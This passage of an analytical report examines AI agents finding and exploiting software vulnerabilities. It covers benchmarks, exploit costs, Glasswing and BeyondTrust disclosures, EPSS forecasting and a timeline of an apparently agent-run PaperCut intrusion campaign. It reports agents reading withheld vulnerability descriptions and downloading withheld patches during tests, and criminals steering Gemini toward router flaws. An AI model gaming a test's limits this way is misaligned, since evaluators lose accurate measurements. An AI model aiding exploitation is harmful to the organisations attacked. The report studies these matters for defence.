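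An attacker rarely needs one particular flaw, though. GPT-5.4 found some way to crash the program in 67.9% of the tasks, more than double the 30.2% that GPT-5.2-Codex managed on an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark. By that measure the gap has narrowed a lot. The 67.9% probably overstates the agents' ability, since many crashes are useless to an attacker and old programs contain flaws that their developers have since removed. Shi and colleagues also describe successful agents as starting by reading a description of the vulnerability, even though this version of the test is supposed to withhold it.

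Two studies of Linux flaws can also be compared. Pu and colleagues took all their flaws from Google's kernel exploit programme, and Lee and colleagues took 89 of their 137 from it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56% of the flaws when given the patch. Without the patch, but with hints about where to look, GPT-5.4 triggered 53% and GPT-5.5 triggered 77%. A year or less of progress in models seems able to make up for not having the patch, though this evidence is only suggestive because the hints and the grading differ.

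Criminals care about the price of a working exploit. A patch mostly saves the work of finding and triggering a flaw. In the Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, triggering 18 known flaws with the help of patches cost $2,200 and turning them into eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,200 per exploit in total. If finding 18 comparable flaws without patches had cost ten times as much as triggering the known ones, and turning them into eight exploits had still cost $15,700, each exploit would have cost about $4,700. If finding the flaws had cost a hundred times as much, each exploit would have cost more than $29,000, and patches would have saved most of that.

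Nobody has published how many times more it costs to exploit an unknown vulnerability in Windows than a known one. The difference looks modest for crashes in open-source software. Pu and colleagues gave agents a patch and paid about $7 per successful crash, including the cost of failed attempts. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only hints and paid about $19 per success, though their set includes two browser engines that proved harder than Linux. Irregular says that Astra's successful runs cost much less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at equal prices per unit of text, but gives no dollar amounts. All of these figures apply only when there is a flaw to find, and an attacker searching without a patch has no guarantee of that.

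### From test scores to real attacks

A model's training data may include old flaws and published exploits for them. Studies by Wang, Pu, Shi and their colleagues compared success rates on flaws disclosed before and after the models' training data ended, and none found a statistically significant difference. This offers some reassurance that the agents weren't just relying on known exploits, but the groups of recent flaws were often small. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 21.7% of older flaws and 13.0% of newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

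After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze. Since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number, the score must be some kind of average, and OpenAI may have calculated the 100% differently. The newer flaws may also be harder. Even so, anyone who quotes the first score should also quote the second.

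Internet access creates a similar problem. In an early version of their test, Lee and colleagues left the agents online, and GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. They found in their records that agents had downloaded patches the test was meant to withhold. In the final runs, which were offline and graded more strictly, GPT-5.5 solved 106. Looking things up ruins a test of discovery, so contamination makes agents look better at finding unknown flaws than they are. But a real attacker exploiting a known flaw can and will look things up, so a strictly offline test may underestimate how well agents exploit known flaws.

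Most of these tests also have no security team to notice crashes or disconnect the server. Cheng and colleagues ran ExploitGym with the optional protections switched off, and Irregular's browser challenge ran without the main sandbox. Irregular tested evasion separately. Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it more than doubled its predecessor's score on long, multi-stage attacks. Poor evasion is a handicap with any kind of flaw, but it is a greater handicap with a zero-day, because defenders who notice the attack can report the flaw and get it fixed.

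Tests also differ from real attacks in how easily an agent can retry. Pu and colleagues ran the agent on their 100 patches twice, and it succeeded on 56 and then 52. If every patch had been equally hard and the runs independent, about 79 would have succeeded at least once. Only 63 did, and further runs, however many, added just one more, so some flaws were easy for the agent and others were out of its reach. Xiao and colleagues found similar unevenness when they gave Mythos Preview 50 tries at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, seven of which it triggered every time. Against a live server, a failed try may crash the machine and alert its owner. Attackers can often avoid this by practising on their own copy of the software until the exploit works, but not if the target is a custom system that only the victim runs.

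The choice of targets may matter more than any of this. Benchmark builders prefer open-source programs written in C and C++, where a crash is a clear sign of success. The KEV lists include many flaws in website plugins, business servers and network equipment. The WordPress plugins in Fang and colleagues' small 2024 test set are closer to what attackers exploit in bulk than V8 is. An agent that struggles with a browser might do very well against a neglected booking system, whether or not the flaw has a CVE number.

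Most attackers can't freely use the models with the best scores. OpenAI's results for Astra come from a restricted form of access for security professionals. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did far worse in Lee and colleagues' tests. GLM-5 solved 13 of the 344 tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 201. That gap may not last, and open-weight models can already find some vulnerabilities, since DeepSeek V4 Pro found Madhavapeddy's OCaml flaw.

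## Whether AI discovery of new vulnerabilities adds to the known ones

Once a vendor patches a zero-day that a defender's agent found, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, or n-day. A customer who updates the next day is safer than before, but one who takes six months may be in more danger, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. More discovery by AI can therefore reduce the risk from unknown vulnerabilities while increasing the risk from known ones.

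### The BeyondTrust flaw

On 31 January 2026, Hacktron AI's agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which controls remote access to companies' most sensitive systems, according to Intel 471's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026). The flaw let anyone who could reach a BeyondTrust server run commands on it without logging in. The agent used variant analysis, which means searching for new mistakes that resemble old ones.

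Harsh Jaiswal, Hacktron's chief research officer, writes that BeyondTrust confirmed the flaw on the day of the report and patched its cloud customers within two days. SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Targeted by Hackers Within 24 Hours of PoC Release* reports that Hacktron warned on 6 February, the day of the public announcement, that roughly 11,000 installations had been exposed to the internet. Customers ran about 8,500 of these themselves and, as Rapid7 notes, stayed at risk until they installed the update by hand. BeyondTrust had fixed the other 2,500 or so before the announcement, so for those customers the agent's discovery simply removed a danger.

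Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) reported no sign of attacks at the time of the announcement. Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) then saw six groups exploit the flaw within a week, the first within four days. According to Greig, they stole data, gained higher privileges and installed further malware, including cryptocurrency miners. Hacktron had withheld the technical details to give customers time to patch, but attackers were targeting the flaw within 24 hours of the release of a proof of concept.

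We don't know whether anyone else would have found this flaw, and the same is true of nearly every flaw that AI finds. If nobody else would have, Hacktron's report led to attacks by six groups that would otherwise not have happened. But if a spy agency would have found it in March, the report may have prevented months of secret access to all 11,000 installations.

### A doubling in seven months

New disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's account of GTIG's study. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year, so a doubling in seven months is much faster than the earlier trend. In September, CISA reported more than 67,000 so far that year, and Greig reports that experts expected 96,000 by the end of December. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming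 Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 by 9 November. At August's pace, the total for 2026 will exceed 110,000.

AI probably accounts for much of the rise, but nobody can say how much because CVE entries have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Greig notes that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. VulnCheck, which is authorised to issue CVE numbers, says it also issued more of them this year. But Markovic writes that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a number. Those missing entries matter less here, since a provider that repairs its own service leaves no unpatched copies with customers.

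Attackers have exploited very few of the new entries so far. GTIG saw exploitation of one in 431 vulnerabilities disclosed this year. VulnCheck's ratio of flaws added to its KEV list to CVE entries published in the same period fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The catalogue is growing much faster than the part of it that attackers use, although they have had only a few months to try the newest flaws.

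### What became of Glasswing's findings

The largest count comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

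Those 129,000 flaws outnumber all the CVE entries published this year up to early November, so at least a quarter of them can't have become separate public entries. Some are presumably in internal systems or cloud services, where a fix creates no n-days for customers. Others may not have been patched yet, or vendors may have fixed them without a CVE number. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how many will require customers to install a patch.

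The public record is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
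| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers and other authorities had also issued 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are similar public notices. A single finding can have both, and some fixes are released without either.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. The other 1,862 came from the 6,009 findings that outside reviewers had confirmed. Some of the roughly 4,100 remaining confirmed findings are duplicates, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Leaving these bugs unreported is especially dangerous because an attacker could find them before the maintainers know they exist.

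The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws is growing too. When *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) opened in May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

### "The receipts"

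Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a persistent critic of these numbers, pointed out in July that Anthropic's 23,019 findings had led to only 126 published CVEs, and that attackers were known to have exploited just one of those. He concluded that the evidence didn't support the hype about dangerous AI discoveries. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

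Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Garrity directly. It hadn't responded to *Infosecurity Magazine* when the magazine published its article on his November update, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) comes closest to a reply, saying that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. In an earlier update, Anthropic also called public disclosures a "lagging indicator" because it waits for users to install a patch before publishing the details.

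Much of the gap exists because the 23,019 were mostly candidates that nobody had checked, while a published CVE comes at the end of a process that can take months. The ratio of published CVEs to candidates is therefore a poor measure of the AI's accuracy. But the delay is also a failure. Garrity found in July that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without being published, and in November Anthropic acknowledged that it had overdue reports of serious flaws.

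In his November update, Garrity wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The 15 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, which marked 217 as fixed. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from the 421 reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) to 629. The ledger may be behind because Anthropic reveals a finding's details there only after its disclosure window closes. The dashboard suggests that maintainers are still fixing about 90 of these flaws a month, which is far too slow for the number of reports coming in.

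Garrity's doubts about the quality of the findings have stronger support. In September he found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had reviewed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities, and nine were still undecided.

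Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate doesn't contradict this. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains, the rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. It may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. Curl's results don't apply to all the candidates either, because curl is a single, unusually well-examined project.

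### Do attackers use what AI finds?

Garrity combined his list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks discoveries made with AI. He checked the resulting 1,061 vulnerabilities against VulnCheck's KEV list. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same as the general rate of 1.4%.

The match is less exact than it looks. Garrity's 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The general rate of 1.4% is a ratio of two different groups of flaws, since about 30% of those added to the list had been public for more than a year. Without them, the general rate would be about 1%. GTIG's rate is lower still, at 0.23%, but GTIG recognises far fewer flaws as exploited than VulnCheck does. Comparing Garrity's rate with GTIG's would make AI-found flaws look nearly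 six times as likely to be exploited as average, when most of the difference could come from using different lists.

GTIG's own comparison makes AI's discoveries look more serious. Half of the vulnerabilities that it thinks AI discovered allow remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine. For other vulnerabilities the share is 26%. GTIG also rated fewer of the AI-found flaws as Low Risk:

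| GTIG's rating | Likely found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low Risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium Risk | 58% | 28% |
| Anything higher | 3% | 3% |

The last row, obtained by subtraction, helps reconcile the two results. High Risk flaws made up more than half of the exploited vulnerabilities that GTIG counted in 2026, but only about 3% of disclosures. AI-found flaws are as likely as other flaws to be High Risk. If all the remaining exploited flaws were Medium Risk, the assumption that makes AI-found flaws look worst, GTIG's figures would imply that attackers exploit AI-found flaws about 1.5 times as often as other flaws. Garrity's 14 cases are too few to rule out that ratio.

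The term "remote code execution" also describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, but not how easily the attacker could reach it or how many people run the software. A dozen of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are in LibreOffice, an office program, where an attacker would typically have to persuade someone to open a malicious document. By November attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity credits to Anthropic. Both were in server software that criminals can attack directly over the internet: the publishing system Ghost and a file server made by Rejetto.

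GTIG attributes the higher share of serious flaws mostly to which code researchers have their agents audit. They tend to choose infrastructure and the code that separates ordinary users from administrators, where mistakes have worse consequences.

### Discoveries that nobody reports

Both comparisons cover only vulnerabilities that somebody disclosed and credited to AI. Criminals who find a flaw with an agent don't report it, so Garrity's 1.3% is mostly an exploitation rate for flaws found by defenders. The rate could stay at 1.3% while attackers built up a large collection of undisclosed flaws.

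There is some evidence that attackers are trying to use AI to find new vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and test exploits. Another group, which may be linked to China, pushed Google's Gemini model into researching flaws in TP-Link routers that would let attackers in without a password. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also caught criminals preparing an AI-developed zero-day, and The Next Web reports that Google worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw. Google can readily notice misuse of its own model, but it can't monitor open-weight models running on private computers.

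Evidence of exploitation can also take years to appear. More than a tenth of the vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added in early 2026 had been public for over four years before anyone saw evidence of attacks. A flaw that an agent found this spring can't appear in that group until 2030. AI's discoveries are newer on average than everyone else's, so their exploitation rate could rise more over time.

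### When reporting a flaw makes people safer

Whether a discovery reduces the total danger depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway. Suppose 1,000 servers run Quayside, the invented file-sharing product, and their owners patch half of the unpatched servers every 30 days. If a defender reports a flaw and the vendor publishes a patch, the servers stay exposed for a total of about 43,000 server-days (1,000 × 30 / ln 2).

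If the defender stays silent and a criminal finds the flaw, he might use it secretly for 312 days, the average in Bilge and Dumitraş's study. That makes 312,000 server-days, plus another 43,000 once the flaw becomes public. Let *p* be the chance that a criminal would have found it, and *w* the danger of a server-day with a public flaw relative to one with a secret flaw. Reporting reduces the expected harm if

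43,000*w* < *p*(312,000 + 43,000*w*)

If a server-day is equally dangerous in both cases (*w* = 1), reporting is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 12%. But many more attackers can use a public flaw. If that makes each server-day ten times as dangerous, *p* has to be above 58%. That threshold would fall to 32% if owners patched faster, fixing half of the remaining servers every 10 days.

Nobody has measured *p*, but it is probably rising. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that the company is seeing more rediscovery. Anthropic's ledger marked 1,654 of 7,349 findings as duplicates in November, though Anthropic's own models may have found some of these bugs twice. Garrity had also found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic told them. Keeping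 a flaw secret doesn't keep *p* low for long, because an unpatched flaw will still be there when attackers get better models.

In response, Anthropic will shorten its deadlines from January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days to deal with serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. Attackers will have less time to find a flaw while it is still secret, but people who are slow to install patches will also have less time before the details come out.

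Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the serious reports that are already overdue. Any of these flaws that are still unpatched by then will be public, and users won't be able to fix them by updating.

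## Whether exploitation can still be predicted

Attackers seem to use only a small share of the flaws that become public. VulnCheck's ratio for early 2026 was 1.4%. In an article reposted on longform.social, Michael Roytman of Empirical Security, which builds prediction models, says that in 2025 about 700 of roughly 48,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.5%, showed evidence of exploitation.

A company that knew in advance which 700 vulnerabilities to fix could safely postpone nearly all the others. Companies have to postpone many fixes anyway. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities per month. Choosing which to fix has since become harder. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, while another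 tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025.

So most patching depends on predicting which flaws attackers will exploit. If agents make attackers' choices unpredictable, companies will leave the wrong flaws unpatched, and known vulnerabilities will become more dangerous even if companies patch as quickly as they do now.

### How EPSS makes a forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every published CVE a new score each day, which estimates the chance that somebody will observe exploitation of the flaw in the next 30 days. A score of 0.05 means a 5% chance.

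To build version 3, Jacobs and colleagues collected 1,477 variables for each CVE, such as whether exploit code is public, whether CISA lists the flaw as exploited, how often people mention it on Twitter, what type of mistake it is and how old it is. Most of the variables record which vendor's product has the flaw.

To find out which flaws attackers had used, the team took four organisations' records from decoys and intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of attack in network traffic. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these systems recorded attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. This share is well above VulnCheck's, probably because sensors record any attempt that matches a known attack pattern, including failed ones. The team then trained a machine-learning program to identify which combinations of variables tended to come before attacks.

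The first version of EPSS used 16 variables, fit in a spreadsheet, and predicted exploitation over a whole year. Users found a year impractical because they were usually deciding what to include in the next round of patches. The second version switched to a 30-day forecast and central scoring. Central scoring meant that users could no longer score flaws that aren't public, so EPSS can't help with undisclosed zero-days.

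The current, fifth version came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data. Empirical Security maintains the model and sells support for it, so an outside test would be more convincing.

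### Adding up the months

A company may also want to know whether attackers have probably used a flaw at some point already. The US standards body NIST proposed a measure for this in 2025, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which combines a flaw's successive EPSS scores. If a flaw scored 5% in each of three 30-day periods, the chance that it escaped exploitation in all three is 0.95³, or about 86%. The chance that somebody exploited it at least once is therefore

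1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The three chances can't simply be multiplied, because the months aren't independent. Suppose that out of 100 flaws with a score of 5%, five suit attackers, who use them every month and never touch the other 95. After three months attackers have still used only 5% of the flaws, not the 14% that multiplying would give.

Small errors in the scores also add up. A flaw that scores 1% in every period for five years, or about 60 periods, gets an estimated 45% chance of past exploitation. If the true chance was 0.2% per period, the estimate should have been 11%. A model that slightly overrates quiet old flaws can therefore make many of them look exploited.

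### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a patching rule works. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule flags, and efficiency is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Suppose attackers will exploit 20 of 1,000 new flaws. A rule that flags 500 flaws, including 15 of the 20, has a coverage of 75% and an efficiency of 3%. Most IT departments would prefer a rule that flags only 60, including 14 of the 20, because its coverage is slightly lower, at 70%, but its efficiency is much higher, at 23%.

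The usual rule is to patch every vulnerability that scores at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which measures how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that this rule flagged 50.7% of all scored CVEs, with 74.6% coverage and about 6% efficiency. EPSS achieved roughly the same coverage by flagging 6% of CVEs, with 47% efficiency.

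Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, tested a rule that combines the signals. It treats a flaw as urgent if its severity is at least 7 and either CISA lists it as exploited or its EPSS score is at least 0.088. They applied it to 28,377 vulnerabilities published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security vendors' reports named 90 of these as exploited. The severity rule alone marked 16,182 flaws as urgent, including 81 of the 90. The combined rule marked roughly 850, about 95% fewer, including 77 of the 90 (85.6%).

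That is a large reduction, but CISA's list alone did better, catching 78 of the 90 while flagging only about 105 flaws. The comparison favoured the list unfairly, because Shimizu and Hashimoto used the version from 30 April 2023, the last day of the period. By then CISA had added many flaws because attackers were already using them. The result shows that the list is a good record of reported attacks, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could have predicted them. EPSS, also with scores from the last day, caught 44 of the 90, and only seven of those were missing from CISA's list.

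Results also depend heavily on who decides what counts as exploited. Shimizu and Hashimoto set their results beside earlier ones from Jacobs and colleagues, who used sensor data:

| Rule | Efficiency, sensors | Coverage, sensors | Efficiency, vendor reports | Coverage, vendor reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 3.9% | 82.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| On CISA's list | 53.2% | 5.9% | 74.3% | 86.7% |
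| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 45.5% | 82.0% | 4.9% | 48.9% |

EPSS looks excellent when tested against sensor data, the kind it was trained on, but mediocre when tested against vendors' reports. CISA's list shows the opposite pattern. Sensors mostly record mass scanning, while vendors report the intrusions their customers notice.

### A forecast without hindsight

A fair test gives the model only what defenders knew at the time. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by CVSS, then checked which flaws CISA added to its list over the following 180 days.

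| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later listed by CISA | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught two of the 40 flaws from 2025, so EPSS was about eight times better than chance. It still missed 24 of them, and fewer than 1% of the flaws it selected ended up on CISA's list within the 180 days.

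EPSS's coverage fell from 40% to 27% in 2026, but the drop could easily be chance, because the second figure is based on only 11 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 61%. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that agents are making attackers harder to predict. CVSS's apparent advantage is no more certain. So many flaws shared a score of 9.8 that the tie-breaking method decided most of the CVSS selection, and a different method could have caught anywhere from one to five of the 11. Both periods also predate version 5 of EPSS.

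Timing is a bigger problem. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that CISA had listed by the day of the forecast. CISA listed 132 flaws from the 2025 group within about seven months of publication, and 92 of them were on the list by day 30. Forecasting after a week instead of a month helps only somewhat, because CISA had already listed 70 by then. From the early 2026 group, it listed 27 in the first week and only 16 more in the next six months. Some of the flaws listed early were presumably zero-days, which attackers were using before EPSS could score them.

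A timely forecast can be useful. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 had an EPSS score of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after 30 days. CISA listed it on 11 March, more than seven weeks later. However, sensors may have been recording attacks well before then, in which case the high score reflected exploitation that had already begun. Netzer (2026) makes this criticism in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, after following 18% of CISA's listed flaws for six months. Figures in Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) are consistent with this. In mid-2026, 25 of the 32 flaws with a severity of at least 9 and an EPSS score of at least 50% were already on CISA's list.

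### If exploit writers are no longer scarce

Anthropic, whose models caused much of the worry about AI exploits, still recommends EPSS. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes its advice to patch the listed flaws first and then everything above a chosen EPSS score. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, security leaders were divided, and some thought EPSS relied on lagging data and was already obsolete.

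The argument that EPSS is obsolete builds on Ptacek's point about scarce experts. EPSS was trained on attacks from a time when there were too few experts to exploit most flaws. If agents remove that limit, the old pattern no longer applies.

This argument applies more directly to Microsoft's own ratings. Its Exploitability Index rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it fixes, which depends largely on how hard a working exploit is to write. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 low-rated flaws in Anthropic's Windows tests, though triggering a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. Ratings based on how hard exploits are for humans to write will need recalibrating. EPSS learns from what attackers do rather than estimating difficulty itself, so it can adapt once they change their behaviour, but only after some of them have attacked.

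These systems didn't agree before agents arrived, either. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which Koscinski and colleagues ranked 600 Microsoft flaws by CVSS, EPSS, Microsoft's index and a fourth system. It reports that only five flaws made the top 100 in all four. Random lists would have shared about half a flaw on average, so the systems agree more than chance would produce, but still on few flaws.

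Attackers also left flaws alone for reasons other than a lack of skill. Jacobs and colleagues found public exploit code for 24,133 vulnerabilities, about twice as many as the 12,243 for which sensors detected attacks. For 2025, Roytman counts fewer than 3,000 flaws with public proof-of-concept code and about 700 with evidence of exploitation. Even if all 700 had public code, attackers would have ignored roughly three quarters of the flaws for which somebody had already written at least part of an exploit. A flaw is of little use to a criminal if hardly anyone runs the software, if he can't reach it from the internet, or if it gives him nothing he can sell.

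This is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which every flaw an agent can exploit gets exploited. It's weaker evidence against milder versions, because a proof of concept may only crash a program, and an agent could now turn that crash into a working exploit. Agents can also make small targets worth attacking by reducing the work the rest of the attack takes, as Ptacek expects.

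Whether EPSS stays useful depends on how agents change attackers' behaviour. If attackers exploited three times as many flaws of the same kinds as before, its probabilities would be too low, but it would still rank the flaws correctly, so a company that patches from the top of the list would be barely affected. If attackers moved on to kinds of flaws they used to ignore, the ranking would also be wrong, and retraining couldn't correct it until sensors had recorded enough of the new attacks.

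### Exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure

By the middle of 2026, attackers weren't taking up new flaws in proportion to their number. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication had barely changed since 2024. Counts from later in the year show exploitation rising, but still well behind disclosure:

| Source | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
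| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | up 45% | up 10% |
| Rapid7 (2026), severe flaws only | Second quarter of 2026 with that of 2025 | up 100% | steady, at about 40 |
| Cisco Talos, October | Year on year | up 105% | up 37% |
| KBY Technologies, on CISA's list | 2026 to 27 November with 2025 | not given | up 45% |

The Talos figures come from Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). The last row comes from *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), in which KBY Technologies, a small firm, reports its own count.

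Hinton also reports that Microsoft's monthly release, which averaged about 100 advisories before June, had 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited one of them, according to Talos, but Talos published its count on release day, so it could only include zero-days. It will take months to learn how many of the other 1,414 are used against people who patch late.

The slow growth is reassuring about the number of attacks, but it doesn't show whether EPSS still ranks flaws well, because attackers could exploit as many flaws as last year but choose quite different ones. Some of the reassurance is also circular because it depends on EPSS. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports a June forecast that the patching burden will stay flat if we count only flaws that attackers are using or will probably use soon. A similar analysis, *CVE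 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), counts a flaw as "actionable" if CISA lists it or its EPSS score is above 10%. That count would also stay flat if EPSS no longer gave high scores to the flaws that attackers want.

### Drift, and attacks that EPSS can't learn from

EPSS gets less accurate with age. Empirical Security says that version 3's accuracy declined slowly and slightly in the two years before version 4 replaced it in March 2025. Agents couldn't yet do much of this work then, so some drift is normal. The later figures don't show whether the drift has sped up. Version 3 scored 0.779 on its original test and version 4 scored only 0.514 in May 2026, but version 4 also predicts malware activity and detections on individual computers, so the two tests probably aren't comparable. Version 5's improvement shows that a better model was possible in 2026, but it doesn't show that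 AI had made the previous model fail.

Some attacks by agents might never show up in such tests. Most of the sensors behind version 3 looked for known attack patterns. If an agent writes a new exploit for one company's server and uses it once, the sensors may record nothing. The attack is then missing from both the data used to train EPSS and the data used to test it, so failing to predict it doesn't lower EPSS's measured accuracy.

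Even before agents, EPSS was weak at predicting quiet attacks. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a security blog, cites MongoBleed, which had an EPSS score close to zero even though CISA had listed it as exploited. The blog calculates that patching only vulnerabilities that score above 10% would miss half of CISA's list, while lowering the threshold to 0.1% would mean patching nearly a quarter of the year's CVEs.

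AI is also making public exploit code a less reliable input to the model. In February, VulnCheck (2026) reported more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025. Much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. That probably explains why VulnCheck's number is so much higher than Roytman's. A public exploit is now weaker evidence that a capable person has taken an interest in a flaw. Version 5 is better at identifying useful exploit code, but no filter can find code that attackers keep to themselves. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

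Other flaws have no score because they aren't in the official CVE list yet. On 5 October, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that appeared in public advisories but not in that list. Vendors had already shipped fixes for these flaws, and exploits for some of them were public.

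## How agents got in during real intrusions

Records of exploited vulnerabilities group AI agents with all other attackers. To learn how agents get in, we have to look at individual break-ins, but investigators have documented only a few in enough detail to tell.

A vulnerability counts as known here if its fix was public when the attacker used it against that victim, even if someone else had used it earlier as a zero-day. An attack counts as an agent's only if there is evidence that an agent carried it out. Cases in which a person ran the attack and AI may have helped with the code form a separate group.

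### Four days after the PaperCut advisory

The most complete record concerns PaperCut NG and MF, two versions of a program that schools and offices run on their own servers to track and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 the vendor published an advisory about two flaws that together let anyone who could reach a PaperCut server run programs on it without logging in. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that some attackers had already used the two flaws as zero-days in late August.

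On 31 August another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, opened an empty workspace and started on the same flaws. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy sensors across the internet, had been watching one of this operator's servers since July and reconstructed what happened:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator downloads the advisory and PaperCut's software from before and after the patch |
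| 15:54 | Comparison of the two versions and work on an exploit |
| 16:35 | Construction of a practice network with a vulnerable server |
| 18:39 | First real victim, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign begins, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 23:12 | More than 223 PaperCut systems breached so far |
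| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in of the campaign |

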